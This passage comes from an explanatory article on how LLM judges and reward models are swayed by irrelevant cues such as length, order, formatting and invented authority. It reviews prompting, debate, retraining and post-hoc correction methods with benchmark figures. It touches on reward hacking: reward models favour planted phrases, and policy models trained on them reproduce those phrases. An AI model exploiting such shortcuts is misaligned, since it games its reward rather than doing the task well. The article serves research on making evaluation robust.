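| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 78.5% | 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 70.0% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 60.0% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 62.3% | 65.3% |

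Claude gained 11.5 points on MT-Bench with the combined prompt, but its style bias did not fall. Some of the gains on MT-Bench are related to ties. People called 24% of these pairs a tie, and a judge gets credit for those pairs only if it also calls them ties. Gemini 2.5 Flash declared ties on just 4% of pairs with the plain prompt. Order swapping alone, which produces more ties, gave it 4.7 of the 7.5 points it gained from the combined prompt.

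On LLMBar one answer is always better, so every tie counts as an error. Swapping lowered accuracy for all five judges, by 11.1 points for GPT-4o. Soumik concludes that swapping discards correct verdicts, but verdicts that change with the order are little better than guesses (see the section on swapping). If each tie counted as half right, accuracy would probably be close to its level with the plain prompt, so how much swapping hurts depends on the consequences of a tie in practice.

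Soumik worked alone and ran the experiments between April and June 2025, so the judges are now old. The original style pairs always showed the markdown answer first, so a preference for markdown couldn't be separated from a preference for the first answer. A revision in June 2026 added mirrored pairs, which changed the style figures. The paper gives the number of MT-Bench improvements that remain significant after correction for multiple testing as two in some places and three in others.

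Choosing a stronger judge may reduce bias more than any of these prompts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar. Reversing the order of the answers changed 32.0% of verdicts for the small Qwen3-1.7B but only 11.7% to 14.7% for the much stronger MiniMax models. The bias toward answers with meaningless padding also fell, from 0.547 to about 0.13.

Reasoning steps do little to reduce style bias, perhaps partly because a judge can form a preference first and then argue for it. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) try to prevent this by making the judge collect evidence first. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with quotations from the source. It can't change these notes later and has to base its scores and ranking on them. The judge saw the same summaries with true author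 labels, swapped labels, meaningless badges or no labels. Its verdicts and explanations were markedly less sensitive to these labels with the locked notes than with the baseline prompts. Locking the notes can't help, though, if the cue has already influenced them.

### Naming the cue

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) told the judge which cue to ignore, which none of Soumik's strategies does. They tested three newer judges (Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B) on seven cues, with 500 examples for each cue. For six of the cues, the score is how often the judge picks the better answer when the cue favours a worse one. For the seventh, answer order, it is how often the verdict stays the same when the answers swap places.

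The warning names the cue and explains why it is irrelevant. The warning about authority, for example, states that fake citations don't make an answer correct and that a casual answer may still be right. The standard prompt already asks the judge to be objective and avoid bias, so any improvement has to come from the more specific instructions.

In self-critique, the judge reads its earlier verdict and a description of the cue, reasons about whether the cue influenced that verdict, and answers yes or no. It then sees this analysis and decides again. The table shows Claude Opus 4.6's scores, including those for a critique that doesn't name the cue and for a separately trained bias detector.

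| Cue | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-critique | Critique without naming the cue | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 94.8% | 97.8% |
| Order | 87.4% | 85.6% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 82.0% |
| Claimed majority opinion | 95.4% | 96.8% | 97.4% | 95.4% | 96.4% |
| Cheerful tone | 86.4% | 90.8% | 89.8% | 90.2% | 87.6% |
| Invented authority | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 80.8% | 81.2% |
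| Confidence | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Formatting | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% | 97.4% | 95.0% |

Self-critique improved 20 of the 21 scores across the three judges, with an average gain of 4.6 points. Only gpt-oss-120b's consistency across orders fell, from 80.0% to 78.2%. Claude's consistency across orders ranged from 91.2% to 92.6% in repeated runs with self-critique, so differences of about a point mean little.

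The warning improved 13 scores and lowered seven. Two thirds of its total gain came from the authority cue, and it added only 1.3 points on average across the other six. Formatting scores fell slightly for all three judges, as did length scores for two of them. These drops are small enough to be chance, but a warning seems to do little about formatting and length, the two cues that cause the most trouble on leaderboards.

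However, the warning beat self-critique for every judge on invented authority. Gemma's score rose from 51.0% to 74.8% with the warning and to 65.6% with self-critique. Claude made 106 errors with the standard prompt. Self-critique corrected 28 of them. The warning corrected 62 but also turned about three correct verdicts into wrong ones.

One of the errors that self-critique missed shows why. The question was what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed. The right answer said there was no link between the vaccine and autism, and the wrong one said the paper had documented one. In its critique, Claude recognised that the paper was fraudulent. But it decided that the verdict wasn't biased, because the judge could have chosen the wrong answer for addressing the question more directly.

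Self-critique requires working out why the judge chose an answer, which is harder than working out whether the answer is true. The judge is also prompted to say no in ambiguous cases. A warning avoids this problem because the judge discounts the citation while it is still choosing an answer.

These tests can't detect overcorrection, except perhaps for order. The cue always favours the worse answer, so a judge could score 100% on authority by rejecting every answer with a citation. For authority, confidence and formatting, the researchers also rewrote the right answers to sound casual or hesitant, or removed their formatting. Testing whether a warned judge still gives proper weight to a good source would require pairs in which the right answer has the citation, similar to the easy pairs in RM-Bench.

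### A detector trained to spot biased verdicts

*Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) introduces the detector in the table, called the Reasoning-based Bias Detector. It is a separate model that reads the question, the answers and the judge's verdict, then writes an analysis and a yes or no on whether the verdict is biased. If it finds bias, the judge reads the analysis and decides again. The process repeats until the detector finds no bias or reaches a limit on rounds.

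To train the bias detectors, the researchers ran judges on examples with and without a cue. They labelled a verdict as biased if the judge was right without the cue and wrong with it. A larger reasoning model wrote an analysis of each case, and the researchers kept the roughly 1,670 that reached the correct label. They used these to train models of four sizes to detect bias from length, order, claimed majority opinion and cheerful tone.

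Across eight judges, the 8-billion-parameter version of the detector raised average accuracy by 37.2 points on tests of length bias, 9.9 on majority opinion and 8.5 on tone. It also raised consistency across answer orders by 7.2 points. Most of the benefit came from the detector's written analysis. On the length tests, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 76.4% when it was given only the detector's yes or no, and to 91.2% when it was given the analysis. A plain warning about length raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy only from 56.2% to 57.6%, while the detector raised it to 94.0%.

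The large gain on length may come partly from a shortcut, which is to pick the shorter answer. In this test, each maths problem starts with a right and a wrong answer that both show their working. The researchers then cut the right answer down to the bare number, so it averages 2 tokens against 139 for the wrong one. With the detector, Llama-3.1-8B picked the bare number on 92.0% of pairs, up from 20.2%. But it was right on both versions of a pair only 44.0% of the time, so it was right on at most 52% of the original pairs (the 44% plus the 8% where it got the shortened version wrong).

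The detector raised the judge's accuracy well above what it was on answers of similar length, so it did more than cancel the effect of length. It may have solved the problems for the judge. It may also have learned that the shorter answer is correct, which was always true in its training examples for this cue. Yang and colleagues found that a version trained only on the yes-or-no labels did tend to treat shorter answers as better.

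When Yin and colleagues applied the same detector to cues it hadn't been trained on, it lowered five of nine scores. These losses were all on confidence and formatting, and were at most 2.6 points. The detector improved the results on authority for all three judges.

The detector did more damage to consistency across orders, even though it *had* been trained on this cue. Consistency fell from 87.4% to 82.0% for Claude, from 80.0% to 76.2% for gpt-oss-120b and from 83.7% to 60.4% for Gemma. This is probably because the detector sees only one order at a time, so it can't check whether the other order produces the same verdict. When the two verdicts agree, overturning only one makes them inconsistent. The judges in the original study had more room to improve, since they had been right in both orders on only 35% to 60% of pairs.

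### Who knows which cue to name?

Writing a warning requires knowing which cue will mislead the judge. That is easy with the order of the answers, since every pairwise comparison has one, but harder with a cue that nobody has noticed yet. Yin and colleagues therefore also asked Claude Opus 4.6 whether "any systematic bias" had affected its verdict, without naming one.

This generic critique worked about as well as the specific one for order and tone. Since the standard prompt allows no explanation, part of the benefit on these cues may come from letting the judge reason and decide again. For length, though, the generic critique gained 0.8 points and the specific one 4.6. For authority, the gains were 2.0 and 5.6 points, so on both cues most of the gain came from naming the cue. The generic critique did not help with majority opinion or formatting, where Claude was already right more than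 95% of the time.

Giving the critic a list of all seven cues, without saying which one applied, recovered most of what the generic version lost. It reached 97.8% on length and matched the specific critique on authority, but lowered the score on majority opinion from 95.4% to 94.4%. A standard checklist of known biases may therefore be enough for familiar cues, though the experiment doesn't test a cue that is missing from the list.

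### Debate among judges

A second model can also be used to challenge a first verdict. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a judge score two answers, then had a critic give its own assessment, with a prompt that encouraged it to disagree. The judge then revised or kept its scores, and the exchange ran for up to three rounds.

The researchers compared this with a meta-judge, a model that reads several judges' independent verdicts and either selects one or writes its own. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini's final verdict on MT-Bench stayed the same after they swapped the answers, lengthened one or claimed that most people preferred one.

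| Method | Order | Length | Claimed majority opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 79.3% | 71.6% | 74.6% |
| Debate with a copy of itself, three rounds | 64.8% | 59.8% | 70.4% |
| Meta-judge selects from four verdicts | 82.3% | 72.9% | 74.0% |
| Meta-judge writes its own verdict after reading four | 81.9% | 76.2% | 77.7% |

Debate made verdicts less consistent for every pair of models, including the stronger ones. Most of the drop came in the first round, and later rounds did little to reverse it. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but some of the effect may be random variation, because two long debates about the same answers can end differently even without any cue. An instruction to reason first favours neither answer, yet adding it alone also lowered consistency, from 83.5% to 71.9% for GPT-4o-mini.

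The critic's instructions probably matter a great deal. In *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026), six models scored Korean essays from 1 to 5, either alone or in a debate between a strict and a lenient judge. Human scores averaged 3.49, single judges' scores 3.35 and debate scores 2.90, so the strict judge pulled scores down more than the lenient one pulled them up. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.64 for single judges, 0.73 for debates in which both judges had the same neutral prompt, and 0.94 for debates between a strict and a lenient judge. Debate increased the error even with neutral prompts, but most of the increase came from the assigned roles.

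A critic without the bias can help. Ma and colleagues used a model modified so that the order of the answers doesn't affect it. After three rounds of debate with this critic, GPT-4o-mini's consistency across orders rose to 83.1%, compared with 64.8% when it debated a copy of itself. Adding the modified model's verdict to those a meta-judge reads made little difference, because the meta-judge didn't favour it over the others. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* found that models that conform strongly to one another can settle on a shared bias, and that mixing different models weakens this effect.

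Debate may still improve accuracy on some tasks. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes debate as an improvement on majority voting, which can fail even when some judges have the right answer. But a gain in accuracy wouldn't show that the judges were less sensitive to the length or order of answers.

The meta-judge was the safer design, although it mostly avoided adding bias rather than removing it. Across all the combinations tested, it was slightly less consistent than a single judge, usually by less than 2%. It did worse with only two verdicts and became more consistent across answer orders when it had more. A meta-judge that reads four verdicts needs five requests per comparison, while judging the pair in both orders needs two.

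## Can a judge be trained to ignore a cue?

A warning or a self-critique must be repeated for every verdict because it does not change the judge. Developers can instead retrain a judge or reward model on examples in which the cue does not predict quality. Retrained models resist cues much better in tests. But most tests use the same kinds of cue as the training did, and some models seem to have learned to penalize the cue instead of ignoring it.

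### The condition and how to teach it

The goal is a score that doesn't change when only the cue changes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, write this as

$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

Here T is a question with its answer, z is a value of the cue, such as a length of 100 words, and T(z) is the question and answer as they would have been with that value. Statisticians call this property counterfactual invariance. It is stricter than requiring the average treatment effect, described in the first section, to be zero, because that average can be zero even when a judge rewards some answers for being long and penalizes others for it.

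A cue-perturbed pair can teach this property in several ways. One is to label the two versions a tie. If Δ is the gap between their rewards, training tries to minimise

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln \sigma(\Delta) + \ln \sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

The loss on a pair labeled a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the gap Δ between the two scores is 0. It rises to 0.81 at a gap of 1 and 1.55 at a gap of 3. For small gaps the loss is close to 0.69 + Δ²/8, so a tie label has nearly the same effect as a consistency penalty, an extra term that grows with the square of the gap.

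Another way is to break the link between the cue and the labels. Suppose one answer in each of 1,000 training pairs has bold text, and it is the better answer in 700 of them. Adding 400 pairs with bold text on the worse answer makes the count 700 to 700, so bold text no longer predicts the label. Adding 1,000 such pairs instead makes it 700 to 1,300, and the model can improve its predictions by penalising bold text. Tie labels don't risk this overcorrection, but they require two versions of an answer that are equally good.

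### Crome

Nobody has a complete list of the cues a reward model should ignore, so Crome, a training method from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), instead varies the qualities in an answer that should count. It starts with ordinary preference pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the qualities that matter for each question, such as accuracy or relevance, then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them, changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

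Next, the researchers attach two answers to an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. For example, two explanations of photosynthesis are equally useless under a question about tax returns, however clear or long they are. A rewrite that makes an explanation clearer often makes it longer too, so the ties train the model not to reward length alone. Finally, the researchers discard the new pairs that an ordinary reward model already gets right with confidence, and train on the rest together with the original pairs.

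A reward model could satisfy these ties without becoming fairer, by giving every off-topic answer the same low score while still rewarding length in on-topic answers. But what a model learns from the ties seems to carry over to on-topic answers at least partly, because models trained with ties did better than models trained only on the improved and degraded answers.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, for models built on Google's Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs to the training data.

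| Type of model | Training | Average | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores one answer | Ordinary | 79.1% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| Scores one answer | RRM | 83.5% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| Scores one answer | Crome | 85.5% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |
| Compares two answers | Ordinary | 81.2% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| Compares two answers | RRM | 82.5% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
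| Compares two answers | Crome | 87.8% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Crome's largest advantage over RRM is in safety. The Chat-Hard questions are a better test of whether a judge ignores cues, because they include LLMBar's adversarial pairs, in which the worse answer looks attractive. On Chat-Hard, Crome beat RRM in three of six comparisons across different base models and lost in the other three.

A second benchmark, reWordBench, tests cues that Crome's training never targeted. It alters questions and answers without changing their meaning, for instance by paraphrasing them or adding odd punctuation or irrelevant code. Crome did better than the other models on 21 of 23 such changes. But its accuracy was 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, while RRM's was 21.5% lower. Crome therefore leads on the altered texts mostly because it was more accurate to begin with, and only slightly because the changes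 affect it less.

### Training on misleading cues

Zhou and colleagues train judges directly on twelve named cues, which fall into four groups. Seven concern how an answer is written: length, citations, formatting, confidence, flattery, emotional tone and specific-sounding detail. Two come from the context. One is a claim that most people prefer one answer, and the other is a phrase between the answers ("wait, wait, wait") that makes the later one look like a correction. The third group is the order of the answers, and the fourth is statements of the writer's gender or race.

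The researchers built a test set from pairs in which people had chosen the better answer. For the seven writing cues, Gemini 2.0 Flash added the cue to the worse answer and weakened or removed it in the better one. A stronger Gemini model filtered out rewritten pairs in which the worse answer had become the better one, and 4,504 pairs remained across all twelve cues. The main measure, the Bias Sensitivity Rate from the first section, is the share of correct verdicts that turn wrong once the cue favours the worse answer.

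Without special training, the rate was 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 11.8% for DeepSeek-R1, 12.3% for o4-mini and 26.9% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Four models fine-tuned as judges by their developers had rates of 23.9% to 42.4%, all higher than the first three models' rates. Claude's rate ranged from 1.7% for specific-sounding detail to 22.1% for formatting. Its overall accuracy fell by only 2 points, because 384 verdicts changed from right to wrong but 291 changed from wrong to right. The Skywork reward model in the first section also had many changes in both directions.

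For training, GPT-4o wrote additional incorrect answers with subtle errors and a prominent cue. Judges that give their reasons before a verdict learned to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning on 100 examples per cue, then went through reinforcement learning. In that stage, the judge wrote several verdicts on each comparison. It earned a point for each correct verdict and lost half a point for breaking the required format, and the algorithm made the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

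Reward models give no reasons, so Zhou and colleagues trained them with a contrastive loss:

$$L = -\ln \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + e^{s^-/\tau} + \sum_i e^{\tilde{s}_i/\tau}}$$

The fraction extends the Bradley-Terry formula from two answers to several. It is the predicted chance of picking the good answer, with score s⁺, over the original worse answer, with score s⁻, and the cued wrong answers, with scores s̃. The constant τ controls how strongly score differences affect that chance. A wrong answer whose cue gives it a high score makes up a large part of the denominator, so training pushes that score down hardest.

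| Judge | Training | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, cued pairs | Correct verdicts turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, writes reasons | None | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, writes reasons | Same method, no cued answers | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, writes reasons | With cued answers | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | Ordinary | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% |
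| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | With cued answers | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | Ordinary | 79.8% | 60.0% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | With cued answers | 77.2% | 83.7% | 9.3% |

The training brought a small judge to about the level of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the improvement came from the cued answers. Adding them to the Qwen reward model's ordinary training cut the rate from 33.3% to 14.4%, while using the contrastive loss without them cut it only to 30.4%.

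The loss in general accuracy was modest. Compared with the same training without cued answers, the judge that writes reasons lost between 0.7 and 3.7 points on four general benchmarks. Both reward models improved on RM-Bench, but on JudgeBench the Qwen model fell from 60.9% to 58.3% and the Llama model from 60.6% to 56.6%. Adding more cued pairs didn't help the judge that writes reasons. With one cued pair for every ordinary pair, instead of one for every four, the rate was 11.9% and accuracy was lower on all four benchmarks.

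The accuracy figures also point to overcorrection. A judge that ignored the cue would be equally accurate on the original and the cued pairs. Untrained Qwen lost 10.4 points when the cue was on the worse answer, but the trained version gained 5.3. The reward models went from losing about 20 points to gaining 5.0 and 6.5. GPT-4o had put the writing cues only on wrong answers, so a judge could do well in training by marking the cue down. Some of the gain may come from the filter, which made the cued pairs easier by keeping only those on which Gemini still agreed with people. As with the warnings in the previous section, settling the question would require pairs with the cue on the better answer. Some reward models trained specifically against length do penalise long answers, as the next section describes.

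### Giving suspicious pairs less weight

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use rewritten answers to find out which training pairs teach a shortcut. Simple rules strip the headings from a preferred answer, cut repetition or replace confident phrases with neutral ones. The reward model, partway through training, then scores the original and the rewrites. If m is the original margin over the rejected answer and m_k is the margin after rewrite k, the pair's sensitivity s and weight w are

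$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k |m - m_k| + \mu f, \qquad w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

where K is the number of rewrites, f is the share of them that reverse the preference, and μ sets the penalty for a reversal. Suppose an answer leads by 1.2, by 0.9 without its headings and by 0.7 without its filler phrases. The margins change by 0.3 and 0.5, an average of 0.4, so the pair counts for 0.6 of a normal pair. The rewrites get no labels of their own. DynaCF therefore doesn't teach the model that two versions are equal. It only weakens the evidence that led the model to reward the cue.

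On RM-Bench, style favours the wrong answer in the hard pairs and the right one in the easy pairs. DynaCF raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy on hard pairs from 41.3% to 50.0%, while its accuracy on easy pairs barely changed, from 91.3% to 91.1%. For the 8-billion version, hard accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, and easy accuracy went from 90.3% to 90.4%. This is better evidence against overcorrection than Zhou and colleagues have. Much of the bias remained, though, as the gap between easy and hard accuracy shrank by only 18% for the smaller model (from 50.0 to 41.1 points) and 11% for the larger one (from 40.5 to 36.0). The cues in this test, length and markdown, are also among those the rewrites remove.

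DynaCF needs to recalculate its weights as the reward model trains. When the researchers calculated them only once, before training, hard accuracy fell to 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training, because an untrained reward model hasn't yet learned the shortcuts. Recalculating the weights throughout made training about 12% slower. A more basic weakness is that a large change in margin doesn't prove that the model relied on a shortcut. The rewrite may have removed something useful, in which case DynaCF reduces the weight of a good example.

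### Separating relevant from irrelevant information

Other methods avoid rewriting and change how the reward model represents an answer. *Beyond Reward Hacking* sorts answers into groups by a named cue, such as length, and penalises differences between the groups' distributions of rewards. The researchers acknowledge that matching these distributions is necessary for invariance but not sufficient. The penalty can also be too strict, because long answers may really be better on average. Style control has the same problem. A "conditional" version compares the groups separately among preferred and rejected answers, which allows for some of this difference in quality.

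In one experiment, the phrase "Yes, you are right" opened the preferred answer in 80% of training pairs and the rejected answer in the other 20%. The researchers used reward models trained on these pairs to train language models, then sampled 50 answers to each test question. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase on 92.7% of questions. The penalty reduced this to 62.6%, and the conditional version to 19.8%. In a test on film reviews, the conditional version reduced the bias most, but accuracy on reviews that mentioned the cue fell from an average of about 74% to 58%. The plain penalty removed less bias but raised accuracy to 88%. In all these tests, the penalty was designed for the cue being tested.

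CausalRM doesn't require anyone to specify which cue to ignore. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the model's internal representation of an answer into a reward part and a leftover part. Only the reward part affects the score, and a penalty limits how much information it can hold. A separate network learns to predict people's preferences from the leftover part, while training adjusts the representation to make those predictions fail. The model must still be able to reconstruct the original representation from the two parts together.

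The researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected training answers, then added it at random to both kinds of test answer. On dialogue, an ordinary reward model trained on this data was 11.4 points less accurate than one trained on clean data, while CausalRM was only 1.7 points less accurate. The cue was the same in training and testing, but nothing in the training identified it as a cue.

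It isn't obvious why the split should achieve this. Training removes whatever predicts preferences from the leftover part, including a planted phrase, and the objective doesn't distinguish a predictive cue from real quality. The limit on information may contribute more than the split. InfoRM, an earlier method that has the limit but not the split, lost 4.0 points in the same test.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, reward answers for being about the question. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the question from the answer alone, using four different models' or writers' answers to each question so that individual style averages out. The reconstruction error e is low if the answer sticks to the question. The reward model then trains on

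$$L = -\ln \sigma\big((r_c - r_r) + k(e_c - e_r)\big)$$

where c marks the chosen answer, r as a subscript marks the rejected one, and k sets the strength of the signal. If the chosen answer is closer to the question, the added term is negative and the model has to learn a larger gap in reward. If the chosen answer wanders off, the added term already explains part of the choice and the model learns less from it. In effect, the finished reward is the ordinary one minus k times the error.

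This raised a 9-billion-parameter model's RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%. The decoder never trained on altered copies of answers, yet it preferred the original to a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. When the reward models compared lengthened and re-shortened versions of the same answers, the ordinary model split 25% to 75%, while the new one split almost evenly, 48% to 52%. However, the signal measures relevance, and a wrong answer can still be relevant. The signal also works against safety, since the right response to a harmful request may be to refuse it. Safety accuracy fell from 89.7% to 88.2%, even though the researchers switched the signal off in extreme cases.

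### Cues the judge has never seen

The bias detector in the previous section lowered scores on confidence and formatting, two cues it wasn't trained on. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) designed a training method meant to carry over to new cues. They trained Qwen3-4B on exam questions with only one cue, an invented claim that most people choose a certain option. That option was correct half the time, so the model couldn't gain by always choosing it or always avoiding it.

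The model earned 1 point for a correct answer and a bonus γ₁ for resisting a wrong claim. It lost γ₁ for following a wrong claim and γ₂ for rejecting a right one. These extra rewards can bring back an incentive that the equal split was meant to remove. With two options and no idea which is right, the model expects

$$\text{follow: } \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\gamma_1), \qquad \text{oppose: } \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\gamma_1-\gamma_2)$$

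The two are equal only if γ₂ is twice γ₁. Otherwise an unsure model does better by leaning one way.

On new subjects, accuracy with misleading cues rose from 70.1% to 83.3%. The table shows how much of such a gain comes from ignoring the cue, using 246 validation questions on the same subjects as the training. The gap is the difference between accuracy when the cue favours the right option and when it favours the wrong one. For order, it is the difference between accuracy when the right option comes first and when it comes second.

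| Cue | Untrained, cue right | Untrained, cue wrong | Gap | Trained, cue right | Trained, cue wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion (used in training) | 71.3% | 63.3% | 8.0 | 78.3% | 68.7% | 9.6 |
| Authority | 69.5% | 60.5% | 9.0 | 89.4% | 74.0% | 15.4 |
| Distracting information | 78.8% | 45.9% | 32.9 | 81.7% | 73.9% | 7.8 |
| Order | 92.3% | 41.0% | 51.3 | 87.8% | 63.0% | 24.8 |

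Accuracy with a misleading cue improved in every row, but accuracy without any cue also rose, from 66.2% to 80.8%, because the model had become better at the questions. The effect of the cue itself fell sharply for distraction and order, neither of which was in the training data. The effect appeared to grow for majority opinion, the cue the model had trained on, and for authority, the cue most similar to it, but with so few questions, these increases could be due to chance.

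This is encouraging for order, because a claim about majority opinion has little in common with the position of an answer. Perhaps the model had to guess less often after practice in working through the questions. That would also explain why strong reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 resist Zhou and colleagues' cues fairly well without special training. The researchers point out that the method guarantees nothing about shortcuts other than the claim it balances.

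### When the rewrites contain new cues

Most of this training relies on machine-written text, and a flawed rewrite teaches the judge the wrong preference. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the user writes "I want to argue with you" and the better answer offers a civil debate. The model was asked to add attractive formatting to the worse answer, but it turned that answer into a useful guide to arguing well. Labelling the rewrite as worse would teach the judge to reject a good answer. GPT-4o checked the generated training examples and removed 11.9% for problems like this. Two people then examined 100 of the remaining examples and found that the answer labelled better was still better in 96%, but the intended cue was properly present in only 87%.

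Ties are just as vulnerable. Srivastava and colleagues tried using paraphrases of the same answer as ties, but they note that paraphrasing can change the substance and covers little of the variety in real answers. They also tried rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content, which rarely works perfectly. Ties made by placing two existing answers under an unrelated question avoid these problems because they need no rewriting. These ties gave the best results on RewardBench, but the matched rewrites did best on reWordBench. Variety also matters for other altered pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) aims its altered pairs at specific biases, partly because generic ones can be too similar to be effective.

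DynaCF rewrites answers using fixed rules instead of a language model, and it rejects any rewrite that changes too many words or, in mathematics and code, any number. Even with these checks, the rewrites were good enough for detecting a shortcut but not for use as examples of good answers. When the researchers also trained on them as preferred answers, average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 74.9% to 73.8%.

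A model's writing style can also become a cue. In Zhou and colleagues' training data, GPT-4o wrote the extra wrong answers for most cues, while the better answers came from an existing dataset, so a judge could learn that text in GPT-4o's style tends to be wrong. Their test wouldn't reveal this, because for the writing cues Gemini rewrote both answers in each pair. Crome is less exposed to this problem because Gemini wrote both improved and degraded answers, and many of the same texts appear again in the ties.

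## Can a bias be subtracted from a finished reward model?

Retraining a reward model takes new examples, which can bring in new cues. It takes less work to leave the finished model alone and correct its scores. One method estimates how much reward an answer gets for its length and subtracts that amount. Another finds where the model represents length internally and removes that part before the model calculates the score. Both work well on older reward models that strongly favour long answers. Several newer ones already penalise length in some tests, and subtracting more can make them worse.

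### Subtracting a length curve

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat a reward as the sum of a true reward r* and a bias b that depends only on the answer's length ℓ:

$$r(x) = r^*(x) + b(\ell)$$

To estimate the bias term b, the method plots the rewards of many answers against their length and draws a smooth curve through the points. At each length, it fits a short straight line to the nearby points, giving the closest ones the most weight, then refits with less weight on outliers. When the reward model compares two answers, the method subtracts the difference between their heights on the curve from the difference between their rewards. Suppose a long answer scores 2.0 and a short one 1.7, but the curve's heights at those lengths are 1.6 and 1.0. The long answer's lead of 0.3 becomes 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, so the short one wins.

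The method needs no human labels, and correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor. But like style control, it assumes that long answers are no better than short ones on average. If they are better, the correction also removes some of the score difference that reflects real quality.

On RewardBench, the curve reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.293 to 0.023 across 33 reward models. A fixed penalty per character only reduced it to 0.209, because reward models use different scales, so one penalty can't suit them all. Combining the curve with the fixed penalty raised accuracy by an average of 3.11 points, and the few models that got worse lost at most about a point.

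Huang and colleagues also used the corrected rewards to choose training data. For each question, they paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of five answers, then trained a language model on these pairs with DPO. Using corrected instead of uncorrected rewards raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 7 points for Gemma 2 9B.

### Projecting out a direction

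A language model represents a text as a long list of numbers, its activations, which one can think of as a point in space. Most reward models calculate the reward as a weighted sum of the final activations. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, look for the direction in this space that corresponds to a cue. They average the activations h for examples with the cue (+) and without it (−), take the difference, and scale it to length 1:

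$$\mathbf p = \frac{\bar{\mathbf h}_+ - \bar{\mathbf h}_-}{\lVert \bar{\mathbf h}_+ - \bar{\mathbf h}_- \rVert}, \qquad \mathbf h_{\text{new}} = \mathbf h - \alpha\,(\mathbf p^{\top}\mathbf h)\,\mathbf p$$

The second formula removes an answer's component along that direction. Setting α = 1 removes the whole component, and α = 0.5 removes half.

In a two-dimensional example, let the first number represent correctness and the second length, and let the reward be the first plus half the second. Wordy examples average (2, 5) and concise ones (2, 1). The difference is (0, 4), so p is (0, 1). A correct, concise answer at (3, 1) gets a reward of 3.5, and an incorrect, wordy one at (2, 5) gets 4.5. Projection moves them to (3, 0) and (2, 0), with rewards of 3 and 2, so the correct answer now has the higher reward.

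Unlike the length curve, this method can target cues that are hard to measure on a scale, such as a hesitant tone. It requires access to the model's activations and pairs of examples that are nearly identical except for the cue.

### Reward models that penalise length

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models: four recent, highly ranked ones and a 2023 model based on DeBERTa. For school maths problems from GSM8K, a small Llama model wrote a wrong answer (184 words on average) and a correct one (171 words), then expanded the correct one to about 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct answer to the wrong one, before and after the projection.

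| Reward model | Concise correct, before | Wordy correct, before | Concise correct, after | Wordy correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
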